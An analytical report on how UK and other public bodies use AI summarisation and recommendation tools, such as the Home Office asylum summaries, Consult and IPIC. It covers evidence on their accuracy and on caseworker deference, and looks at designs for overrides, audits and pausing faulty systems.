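### Stating uncertainty without losing trust

Officials sometimes leave ranges out of estimates because they fear readers will stop trusting the number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this on members of the public in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague sentence lowered trust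 in the number almost five times as much as the range did, and the range's effect was not statistically significant.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't change trust in its source. In a second experiment, they found much the same for projections, which are closer to what a policy briefing contains. Politicians may react differently, especially to a range that suits their opponents, but giving them a range such as "take-up of 55% to 85%" looks safer than saying only that take-up is uncertain.

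However, readers may not take in how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. This is another reason to state the two-thirds threshold in words.

### Trials of AI advice with politicians

No completed trial seems to have measured how AI advice changes the choices of politicians or senior civil servants. The closest may be a trial registered in June 2026, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026), to test whether a generative AI platform helps government officials in Sri Lanka use evidence. The registration gives no results. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli et al., 2025) is a registered experiment in which Italian policymakers choose between evidence summaries with different features. It can show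 which kind of summary they prefer, but not what they would decide after reading one.

Other researchers have tested the software more than its effect on decisions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared six language models' reasoning about real Romanian bills with the official explanations. For *PolicyPulse* (2025), 11 policy experts compared an AI research tool with their own methods.

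The experiments on caseworkers described earlier are some of the closest evidence on how people respond to wrong advice, but they may not apply to ministers. Ministers have advisers and opponents who look for mistakes, though they also have less time to read each page and often have a firm opinion before the briefing arrives.

### Sorting 87,738 consultation responses

Governments already use AI one step earlier, to find out what the public thinks of a proposal. The UK government runs hundreds of public consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Consult to sort the responses by theme. A language model suggests themes for each question, the policy team edits the list, and the model then assigns themes to every response. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original responses.

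Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation responses, on a consultation about health and disability benefits. In the test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to individual questions. In the main phase, they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. The evaluation also measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. If Consult finds themes A and B and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 when compared with each other. Reviewers' corrections moved the most common themes by only half a place on average when ranked by frequency.

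These are good results, but the comparison favours the software. Reviewers saw Consult's themes before deciding on their own, so someone who pressed "save" on every response without reading it would have given Consult a perfect score. The reviewers did more than that, since they changed the themes on 27% of responses, but the median check took 19 seconds, and the experiments on AI suggestions give reason to expect some deference. A fairer test would have some reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

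Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that Consult sorted 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that is their total working time, they had less than two seconds per response and can't have read them all. Consult's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But the 83% figure is easier to reach, because Consult only had to match one of the two groups.

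According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027. The potential savings are large, because the existing method can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and take months.

Theme counts show what many people care about, but a consultation isn't a vote, and a single response can matter more than a thousand similar ones. Suppose a tenant tells the city that their heating is included in the rent, so under Option A the credit would go to the landlord. Software could correctly sort this under "concerns about fairness", but officials who saw only the theme would miss the problem. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 in the main phase, as raising something that no listed theme covered. Officials should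 read those responses in full, because they are the most likely to reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

### The facts a minister has to know

Suppose the tenant had written to a government department instead, and the point reached officials but not the minister's briefing. Under English law, ministers can rely on their officials' summary rather than reading every document. But it must contain the salient facts, meaning those so important that a minister who doesn't know them hasn't properly considered the matter.

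The leading case is *National Association of Health Stores and Another*, a 2005 Court of Appeal judgment about a ban on the herbal ingredient kava-kava. According to Casemine, a legal database, the court refused to treat ministers as knowing whatever their officials know, even though civil servants usually act in their minister's name. Otherwise a department could defend a decision by pointing to a fact in a file the minister never saw.

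The court dismissed the appeal. A briefing can leave out a great deal without making the decision unlawful, provided the minister was not bound to consider the missing facts.

The rule concerns what the minister knew, so it shouldn't matter whether an official or a language model wrote the summary. But omissions are more likely to go unnoticed when a model writes it, because an official who has read only the draft, and not the responses, can't tell that it leaves out the tenants. If neither the official nor the minister knew, the legal argument would instead be about the *Tameside* duty to take reasonable steps to get the necessary information. Officials can reduce both risks by listing the salient facts from the original documents before they open the AI's draft, then checking that the draft includes each one.

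The take-up threshold would probably be on that list for a minister choosing between A and B. If officials knew of an earlier scheme in which half the households did not apply, it would be hard to defend a briefing in which they wrote that B reaches 3,000 fuel-poor households without stating that this assumes all of them apply.

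## Checking a proposal before signing

Officials who list the important facts before opening an AI draft can check the draft against their list. This also helps in individual cases, because the proposal and the summary may contain the same mistake.

Britain's data protection regulator expects reviewers to take account of the data behind a decision. A thorough way of doing so has six steps:

1. Read the claim in the claimant's own words and note what they want and why.
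2. Pick out the few facts that decide the outcome and compare each with the original document.
3. Look for important facts that are missing.
4. Confirm that the rule is the right one and that the version is current.
5. Work out which fact, if it were different, would change the result.
6. Compare the conclusion with the proposal, and return to the documents wherever they differ.

Suppose a one-page AI summary of a 50-page asylum interview transcript says that police detained the applicant in 2023 for handing out leaflets and then released them without charge. The transcript confirms this, but the summary omits the applicant's statement on page 38 that police came to their sister's home last month with an arrest warrant.

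A caseworker who only compares the summary's statements with the transcript will find nothing wrong. The third step works better if the caseworker starts from the legal test. A refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution, so the caseworker needs to know what the authorities would do to the applicant now, and a summary that stops in 2023 doesn't cover that. For the fourth step, the caseworker reads the current guidance on how that country treats its critics. For the fifth, the caseworker considers what would turn a refusal into a grant. Evidence that the police are still looking for the applicant could, so the caseworker searches the transcript for it or asks the applicant.

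The comparison comes last because people tend to move towards an AI's answer once they see it, as in the pathology experiment described earlier. The caseworker should settle any difference by rechecking the document, because a compromise makes little sense when one account of a fact is right and the other is wrong.

Few caseworkers can do all this for every file. The first and third steps take longer for longer files, while the time needed for the second depends mostly on how quickly the caseworker can find each fact. The fourth is slow for new staff, and the fifth may mean writing to the claimant and waiting for a reply. Caseworkers with a backlog probably cut the third step first, because skipping it leaves no trace in the file. With 3 minutes and 45 seconds per proposal, a caseworker could check one payslip and the rule that applies to it, which may be enough for a routine benefit claim,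 but could not read a 50-page transcript.

### Why omissions are harder to find than inventions

The time a caseworker needs to check a summary for invented facts depends mainly on the summary's length. If it contains 20 statements and each takes 30 seconds to check, the caseworker needs 10 minutes, however long the transcript is. To be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important, the caseworker has to read the whole transcript, which takes twice as long for 100 pages as for 50.

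A one-page summary of 50 pages has to leave out nearly everything, so a caseworker can't treat every omission as an error. Whether a missing detail matters depends on the law and the rest of the case. Someone with no legal training could spot a wrong date but might not see why a warrant at a sister's home is important.

A participant in Lyu and colleagues' interviews described a near miss in which a social worker used Microsoft Copilot to write a summary of a social care assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read the summary, the client might not have received the right care plan. This is a second-hand account of one incident. The social worker would have been much less likely to notice the error if Copilot had left out one of the client's needs and got everything else right.

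### The 2024 trial of asylum interview summaries

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript, which can be 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker who decides the claim.

The Home Office tested the tool in two decision-making units in 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In May and June, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it; in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

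Caseworkers who used the tool took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a 32% reduction. This implies that the average review time fell from about 72 minutes to about 49, or from 86 seconds a page to 59 for a 50-page transcript. These figures are rough because the caseworkers logged their own times.

The summary may have saved time in two ways. Users said it refreshed their memory and helped them get their bearings, and people who already know the outline of a story can read it faster. But some may also have skimmed pages because they had read the summary. The Home Office measured how long caseworkers took, not how closely they read, so its figures can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters a great deal when the summary leaves something out, because a caseworker who skims page 38 may never learn about the warrant.

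The designers left out references showing where in the transcript each fact in a summary came from, to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it, and some said they saved little time as a result. Of the 26 people who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

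Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the applicants, but the pilot could not test whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries. A seeded error test, with some of the withdrawn summaries placed among practice cases, could have shown how many the caseworkers noticed.

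The department also reviewed a sample of the decisions, found that a similar proportion met its standard in both groups, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. This conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already approved, and even for those the evidence is weak. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases and found that about 80% of the decisions met the standard, a gap of up to nine percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance.

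The department interviewed 11 caseworkers after the second phase, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people may not be good judges of such influence. The Los Angeles caseworkers who answered questions about food assistance had almost no sense of how accurate their chatbot was.

### 203 summaries checked after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the summary tool in April 2026. The Home Office has published no evaluation of the rollout, and the figures on it come mostly from the department's replies to freedom of information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, drew on these replies, written questions in Parliament and two letters from ministers. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) collected the main results.

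Between April and July, department specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. If they chose the summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%.

The other 19 summaries neither passed nor failed, and Illingworth doesn't explain why. Some may have been waiting for a second review, which is required for any summary that fails or is flagged. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time. If those included all 45 failures, they also included 11 others. Even if all 11 came from the 19, eight would remain unexplained.

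In the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. If all 45 summaries that had originally failed were included, at least 15 of them did not fail again. Specialists may disagree quite often about whether a summary is good enough, or the second review may have used a different standard. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the immigration law information service EIN, notes that the exact procedure for failing a summary is unclear.

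Open Rights Group divides the failures at each stage by 203, which gives 22% and 15%, and compares both with the pilot's 9%. The increase is worrying, but the specialists used different criteria in the pilot, when they withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since the rollout, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. They also score relevance, including whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail.

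The one-page summary that omits the arrest warrant could therefore pass, since every statement in it is true and it helps a caseworker get oriented. Omissions are the errors caseworkers are least likely to notice for themselves, so this is a serious flaw in the marking scheme.

Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The small share hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate, since a random sample of 203 is about as informative for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. But checking so few summaries does almost nothing for individual applicants, because nearly every faulty summary reaches a caseworker unchecked.

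Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They almost certainly received many more faulty summaries. Even if the Home Office produced only 1,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 150 bad ones. Perhaps caseworkers didn't notice the faults, or perhaps they read the transcript, ignored the summary and saw no point in reporting it. The seven reports don't show which, and Illingworth is right that they are better evidence of how caseworkers use the inbox than of how good the summaries are.

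Many caseworkers also have little experience. According to EIN's summary of a report by the borders inspector, annual turnover among asylum decision-makers was 42.2%, and those who left had typically stayed only about 11 months. Someone who has decided few claims is less likely to notice when an account lacks something that similar accounts usually contain.

The effect on the whole asylum system is harder to judge. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of initial decisions a month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures give no sign that saving 23 minutes on a transcript has sped up decisions overall. They also don't show that the tool slows caseworkers down, because staffing and policy affect the figures too.

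### Searching for country information

Besides the applicant's account, caseworkers need evidence about conditions in the applicant's country. Since July 2025, all caseworkers have had a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, for finding this evidence. They type a question, and a language model finds and summarises the relevant Home Office country notes.

In a pilot with 50 users and a comparison group of 30, the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Unlike the interview summaries, its answers included references, and users said the information and references were sufficient for 82% of queries. The Home Office says caseworkers still need to open the full country note.

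In the department's survey, 79% of users were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not, but the department did not report how many answers were wrong. These figures can't replace an error rate, particularly because a caseworker who uses the tool to avoid a long search may not know what the full note says.

A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* said that specialists were still testing the tool after its introduction. EIN reports that the minister Anna Turley confirmed the testing had stopped by August 2026. The department logs every question, so it could still check a sample of answers. It has good reason to, because a wrong answer about a country could recur in many applicants' cases, whereas a faulty interview summary affects one.

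### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

In March 2026, Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned on the two tools. The lawyers argue that both tools can filter out facts that a caseworker must legally consider, because they write new text instead of just organising existing documents.

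The lawyers found that caseworkers could not trace a summary's statements back to the transcript, and that applicants could not check the summary. They also found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, and no adequate technical measures or audits to ensure they did. They saw a significant risk that caseworkers would overlook relevant evidence or rely on a material error of fact, either of which can make a decision unlawful.

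They also argued that the *Tameside* duty to inquire is stricter than usual here, so the Home Office must assess and monitor the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. Where an applicant may face torture, they argued, an assessment that relies on the tools without proper safeguards would probably not be rigorous enough to meet human rights law. They added that fairness entitles applicants to know about the tools and see the summaries. They wrote the opinion for a campaigning client, using public information, and it is not a ruling, but most of its factual criticisms match the department's own evaluation.

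The Home Office's main reply is that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told MPs in *Asylum*, a written answer in April, that caseworkers must do so before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted in support of it. A spokesperson later said that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

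If caseworkers read every transcript carefully, an omission from the summary is much less dangerous, because they can still find the arrest warrant on page 38. But careful reading is hard to reconcile with the 23 minutes saved on reviewing transcripts. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, since a good outline can speed up careful reading. Still, the department needs evidence of how caseworkers read before it can both count the full saving and assume that they miss nothing.

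A caseworker can also fulfil a duty to read the transcript without comparing the summary with it. Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. A caseworker could read all 50 pages on Monday, write the decision from the summary on Friday and truthfully report having read everything. The monthly quality check might not reveal this, because according to Illingworth it doesn't cover the summaries.

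Outsiders have little access to the evidence that could settle the dispute. In June 2026, the regulator, the ICO, allowed the department to withhold further material on the evaluation of the pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). It accepted that the material concerned the development of government policy and included information provided in confidence. Bot Mutiny reported that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics, but has not confirmed an inspection.

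Other British bodies have started using similar summaries. The Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service now attaches an AI summary to every referral, about 1,200 a month, and has published no accuracy figure.

### Links, second readers, samples and applicants

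If each of the 20 statements had a source link to the right passage, a caseworker could check them all for invented or distorted facts in about 10 minutes. But the links would not reveal omissions, such as the arrest warrant, or the partner's departure in the benefit claim. Software could also shade the transcript passages that the summary draws on, so that the caseworker could look for omissions in the rest. If the summary draws on 15 of the 50 pages, though, reading the other 35 at the usual speed would take 50 minutes, more than twice the time the tool saves.

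A second reader who goes through the transcript without seeing the summary could also find omissions. Each reading takes 72 minutes, so the time saved on 100 cases would cover about 32 of them. An office could not do this for every applicant without losing the saving, but it could do it only for proposed refusals. A second reader who starts with the summary would take less time but would be more likely to miss facts the summary omits.

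Sampling takes much less work and mainly helps future applicants. If specialists find that the model often drops events after the first arrest, the department can change its instructions to the model. To learn this, it would have to record important omissions as failures, which its marking scheme doesn't require.

The applicant is the person best placed to notice a missing fact. Applicants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could show them the AI summary at the same stage. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

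Even if the department treats the summary as a working aid, it differs from a caseworker's own notes, which applicants don't normally get to correct. A caseworker has to read the transcript to take notes on it, but a summary can reach someone who has not read it yet. A practical objection to letting applicants correct the summary is that many would need an interpreter and legal advice, and waiting for their corrections would delay decisions. Some would ask for additions that make no legal difference, and others would not realise which omissions matter.

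These drawbacks seem worth accepting when a mistake could send someone back to persecution. If an applicant points to page 38, the caseworker doesn't have to search the file and can confirm the correction in a minute or two. Applicant corrections would work well alongside source links, since applicants can spot omissions from the summary and the links let caseworkers check what it says. The office could then prioritize second readings for applicants who have no lawyer and whom it is about to refuse, because they are the least able to tell which missing facts matter.

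## Accepting, changing, rejecting or stopping

If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", a caseworker who finds the arrest warrant on page 38 may have to choose an action that doesn't match their conclusion. Six actions cover most situations.

| Action | When a caseworker needs it | What the system should record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The proposal is right as it stands | The evidence the caseworker checked |
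| Accept with changes | The outcome is right but a detail is wrong | The old value, the new value and the document that supports it |
| Reject | The outcome is wrong | The outcome the caseworker chose instead, and the fact or rule behind it |
| Hold | A decisive fact is missing | The missing fact, who must supply it and when the hold ends |
| Escalate | The caseworker lacks the authority or expertise to decide | The question, who received it and their answer |
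| Report a fault | The same mistake could affect other cases | What went wrong, the software version and who will investigate |

For every action, the system should also keep a copy of the proposal as the caseworker saw it. Suppliers update models and lawyers amend rules, so without that copy nobody can tell a year later what the caseworker agreed to.

A hold needs an end date because officials can easily leave a difficult case on hold. The claimant may have no income in the meantime, so the office should decide in advance what happens when the date passes. It could make a provisional payment, for example, or pass the case to a supervisor.

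Reporting a fault has to be separate from deciding the case, because a caseworker can correct one file while colleagues accept the same mistake in others. The Home Office's inbox for bad asylum summaries received only seven reports in four months. A button beside the proposal could make reporting quicker by filling in the case number and software version, but people will probably stop using it if nobody replies to their reports.

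### The right benefit from the wrong date

Suppose the software proposes housing support of £90 a week from 29 June, the day the claimant sent the completed form. The claimant qualifies, but under this scheme's rules an award starts on the day of first contact, 1 June, and the correct rate is £105 because the claimant's partner has moved out.

If the caseworker accepts the proposal, the claimant loses £420 (four weeks' support) and then £15 a week, for a total loss of £1,200 after another 52 weeks. If the caseworker rejects it, the case may go back into the queue, and a claimant who plainly qualifies gets nothing for now. A considerate caseworker with only these two options might well accept, because £90 a week is better than a delay.

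With a "change" action, the caseworker can correct the date and the rate, link each to the evidence and sign an accurate award. The software then has to recalculate the arrears and redraft the letter, or the claimant will receive an explanation of the wrong amount.

Changes also help the office find the cause of errors. If caseworkers change 50 awards in a month and 40 of those changes move the start date back to the day of first contact, the office can see from the list that the software is using the wrong date. If caseworkers could only accept or reject awards, they would accept some with this fault and reject others, and the office would learn very little about the cause.

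Officials using one Home Office tool apparently can't change its recommendations. Some people on immigration bail have to wear a GPS ankle tag, and officials review the tagging every three months. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which can recommend that a person keep the tag or move to a tracking device that isn't fitted to the body. It can also calculate a "harm score" that sets the minimum time on the tag. According to Privacy International, a campaign group, reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation. An official who thought the tag was justified for now but the minimum period was too long would seem to have no way of recording that.

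Some agencies allow changes only within limits. *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in US public benefits (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), recommends that agencies make clear whether staff can overrule a proposed level of care entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. If a tool proposes 20 hours of home care a week and staff can adjust that by up to 10%, they can award at most 22 hours. A person who needs 30 hours can get them only if staff can also reject the proposal or escalate the case.

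### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The Home Office uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to choose which immigration cases its staff should work on next. IPIC runs on fixed "business rules" that people write, and the Home Office does not train it on past cases. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends a next action. The rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, which managers can narrow, and the tool lists the resulting records in order of priority.

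Privacy International obtained information about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials facing demanding targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without proper scrutiny because accepting is "so much easier and less work".

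The time limits have a less obvious effect than the explanations. Officials may find it easier to reject a proposal if they can still undo the rejection. But an official who accepts too quickly has less time to correct the mistake, and a wrong acceptance can lead to enforcement action against someone.

According to its replies in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office encourages staff to reject any recommendation they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also says that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework systems.

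That last reply weakens the argument that accepting is less work, since staff have more data to enter after they accept a proposal. But they may treat the entry as clerical and not reconsider the case. The reply about targets is also limited, because a department with no target for acceptances can still expect staff to get through a certain number of cases, which favours whichever option is quicker.

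Asking for reasons can still help to find faults. If 40 officials reject one rule's recommendations because the people concerned have already left the country, the people who wrote the rule know what to fix. The ICO quotes a November 2023 reply in which the Home Office told the person who requested the documents that it checks IPIC's data and rules once a year using random samples. Reasons for rejection could therefore reveal a fault months before the annual check. They could also reveal bad data. Privacy International notes that thousands of people have appeared in immigration records with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

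The two sides also disagree about what IPIC does. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations, as well as cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens already living in Britain. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take forward, never whether to grant an application or bail. In November 2024, the ICO accepted the department's account, including its statement that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. However, the ICO was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, which it allowed, and did not rule on whether officials' reviews complied with data protection law.

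Privacy International raised that question in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about both IPIC and the tagging tool. The group argues that the guidance to caseworkers is inconsistent, that the design encourages them to accept recommendations, and that some outputs, such as the harm score, amount to solely automated decisions. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to use it lawfully. Computer Weekly reported that the department could face a ban. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome, so the complaint appears to be unresolved.

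### Who should have to explain

One possible design is to ask officials for reasons only when they reject a proposal. If the caseworker with 120 proposals a day overrides ten of them and needs a minute to write each explanation, this takes ten minutes a day.

Having caseworkers explain only their overrides takes ten minutes and shows the office why they disagree with the software. But only disagreeing creates extra work, so a caseworker who is unsure about a proposal late in the day can avoid explaining the decision by accepting it.

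If caseworkers have to explain every decision, accepting a proposal no longer saves them a minute. But writing the explanations takes two hours, more than a quarter of the working day, and in most of them caseworkers will write that everything was in order. They would probably soon paste in the same sentence each time or have a language model write one. Requiring no reasons also treats the two choices alike and takes no time, but the office learns much less about why proposals fail.

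A random sample is a reasonable compromise. The software could pick one decision in ten, whether or not the caseworker accepted the proposal, and ask for an explanation only after the caseworker has decided. This would take about 12 minutes a day, and caseworkers could not avoid it by accepting the proposal. They should be able to revise the decision then, since people sometimes notice a mistake when explaining their reasoning. On its own, though, this design would leave nine out of ten overrides unexplained.

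The office could recover much of that information by adding a one-click reason to every decision. A caseworker who overrides a proposal would choose the type of error, and one who accepts it would choose the document that best supports it. At five seconds each, 120 clicks take ten minutes, which brings the total to 22 minutes. Some caseworkers will click whatever is at the top of the list, so the office would need to check a few of the reasons against the files. Claimants who are refused still need proper written reasons.

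### Targets, blame and the supervisor's signature

Even a well-designed screen may achieve little if caseworkers suffer for using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two of these are that officials have real authority to override a system and that they have suitable means to do so.

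Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

Targets can limit how often officials override proposals, even when no rule forbids overriding. Suppose a caseworker must finish 80 cases in 450 minutes, and accepting a proposal takes 5 minutes while overriding one takes 20. Accepting all 80 takes 400 minutes. Each override adds 15 minutes, so the caseworker has time for only three. If eight of the proposals are wrong, at least five people get a wrong decision, however good the caseworker is at spotting errors.

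Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, had such targets. According to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without reviewing them properly, partly because internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies avoid rewarding speed. An office that has to keep a target could at least count an override as four acceptances, since an override takes four times as long in this example.

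Fear of blame also discourages overrides. The EDPS mentions the fear of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. If a caseworker pays a claim that the software marked as fraudulent, and the claim is fraudulent, the record shows who ignored the warning. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim on the software's recommendation can blame the software, and the claimant may never appeal. Managers could reduce this fear by judging overrides on the evidence available at the time and by reviewing accepted proposals as often as rejected ones.

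Many offices want a supervisor to approve overrides. The supervisor can catch a careless override, but a caseworker who has to find a supervisor before every rejection will reject fewer proposals, even when rejection is justified. It makes more sense to base the approval requirement on what the decision does. For example, an office could require a supervisor to approve every decision to end housing support, whether or not the caseworker agreed with the software. Ideally, the supervisor should reach a view before seeing the caseworker's, which the EDPS suggests can reduce the bias that a first judgement introduces.

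Officials may also put the employer's interests ahead of fairness without being told to. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. Something similar might happen in a public office that praises staff for cutting spending, although the participants were not public officials.

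When a decision turns out to be wrong, it usually has the caseworker's name on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

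Suppose a caseworker signs an asylum refusal after reading a summary that omitted an arrest warrant. A supplier built the summary tool, one manager left out the source links to save money, and another set the daily target, but only the caseworker signed the refusal. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis in such cases, which would cover the tool and the working conditions as well as the caseworker's actions.

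A caseworker who signs without reading the transcript, despite having it open, plenty of time and full authority, is at least partly responsible. To tell whether a caseworker was in this position, an investigator needs to know how many cases they had that day, whether the evidence was easy to reach, and whether they had tried to hold or escalate the case. Staff may reasonably see such records as surveillance, so the office should agree with them beforehand who can see the records and for what purpose.

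### Who can switch it off

A caseworker who corrects the same mistake in ten files helps ten people, but the software will repeat it in the next file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore lists it as a mistaken assumption that human oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

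Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as including actual power to modify, suspend or end the use of a system. They point out that caseworkers are often in the best position to notice problems but have little authority over how the agency works. An office could let any caseworker report a fault and give a named official the power to pause the affected part the same day. Restarting should require approval from someone more senior who has seen evidence that the repair works. If an outside company runs the software, the contract has to allow for these steps. Ending a system permanently is more of a political choice, because a minister or council will have to answer for the cost of replacing it.

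An office can pause only the part of the system that is failing. If the software misreads start dates, the office can switch off that field and keep the rest. If proposals are unreliable for people with irregular earnings, caseworkers can decide those claims without them. This matters because stopping the whole system also harms people, for example when it delays thousands of correct payments.

Managers should decide what will trigger a pause before they start using a tool, because those with a backlog will find reasons to keep it running. If the tool applies fixed rules, one confirmed error can justify a pause, since a rule that misstates the law for one claimant will misstate it for every claimant it covers.

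Statistical scores and language models inevitably make some errors, so the trigger has to be an error rate. Suppose an office expects 2% of proposals to be wrong and checks a random 200 every week. It should find about four errors. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks, so a trigger of ten would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. But if the error rate doubled to 4%, the sample would contain ten or more errors in only about a quarter of weeks, and the office might take a month to notice. A lower trigger would be faster but would cause more false alarms. Fault reports are a useful second trigger, since three caseworkers describing the same mistake may reveal it before the sample does.

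Outside regulators usually act too slowly to be the main way of stopping a system. In March 2024, the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice against the Home Office over a pilot that placed GPS tags on up to 600 migrants. The ICO had been discussing the pilot with the department since August 2022.

### Reopening cases and working without the tool

Pausing the software does not help people it has already affected. Suppose an office discovers in September that its software has used the wrong start date since March. The office needs to find every award where the date of first contact differs from the date of the form, including those where caseworkers accepted the software's proposal, because these are the most likely to still be wrong. If the office kept a copy of each proposal, a search may take an afternoon. Otherwise, staff might have to open every file.

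The office should then recalculate the awards itself. Inviting people to appeal would help few of them, because most do not know that anything went wrong. The office should start with claimants who face eviction, and it should stop collecting any debt that depends on the faulty date. Awards that were too high are harder to deal with because, although the law may let the office recover the money, the claimant has spent it in good faith. A caseworker should therefore consider each recovery individually.

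The fault may also have spread to other records. The Home Office has stopped GPS-tagging people for arriving by small boat or other irregular routes. But according to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, it can still access the data it collected from them. A benefits office would similarly have to look for wrong fraud flags it had passed to other departments, and keep the faulty decisions out of the training data for its next model.

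Meanwhile, new claims keep arriving, and staff need written criteria they can apply without the software. An office that has relied on a score for years may no longer have such criteria. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that US hearing officers sometimes can't reach a different decision from an algorithm because it has displaced the other criteria. Deciding a small share of cases without proposals throughout the year would keep both the criteria and the staff's skills in use.

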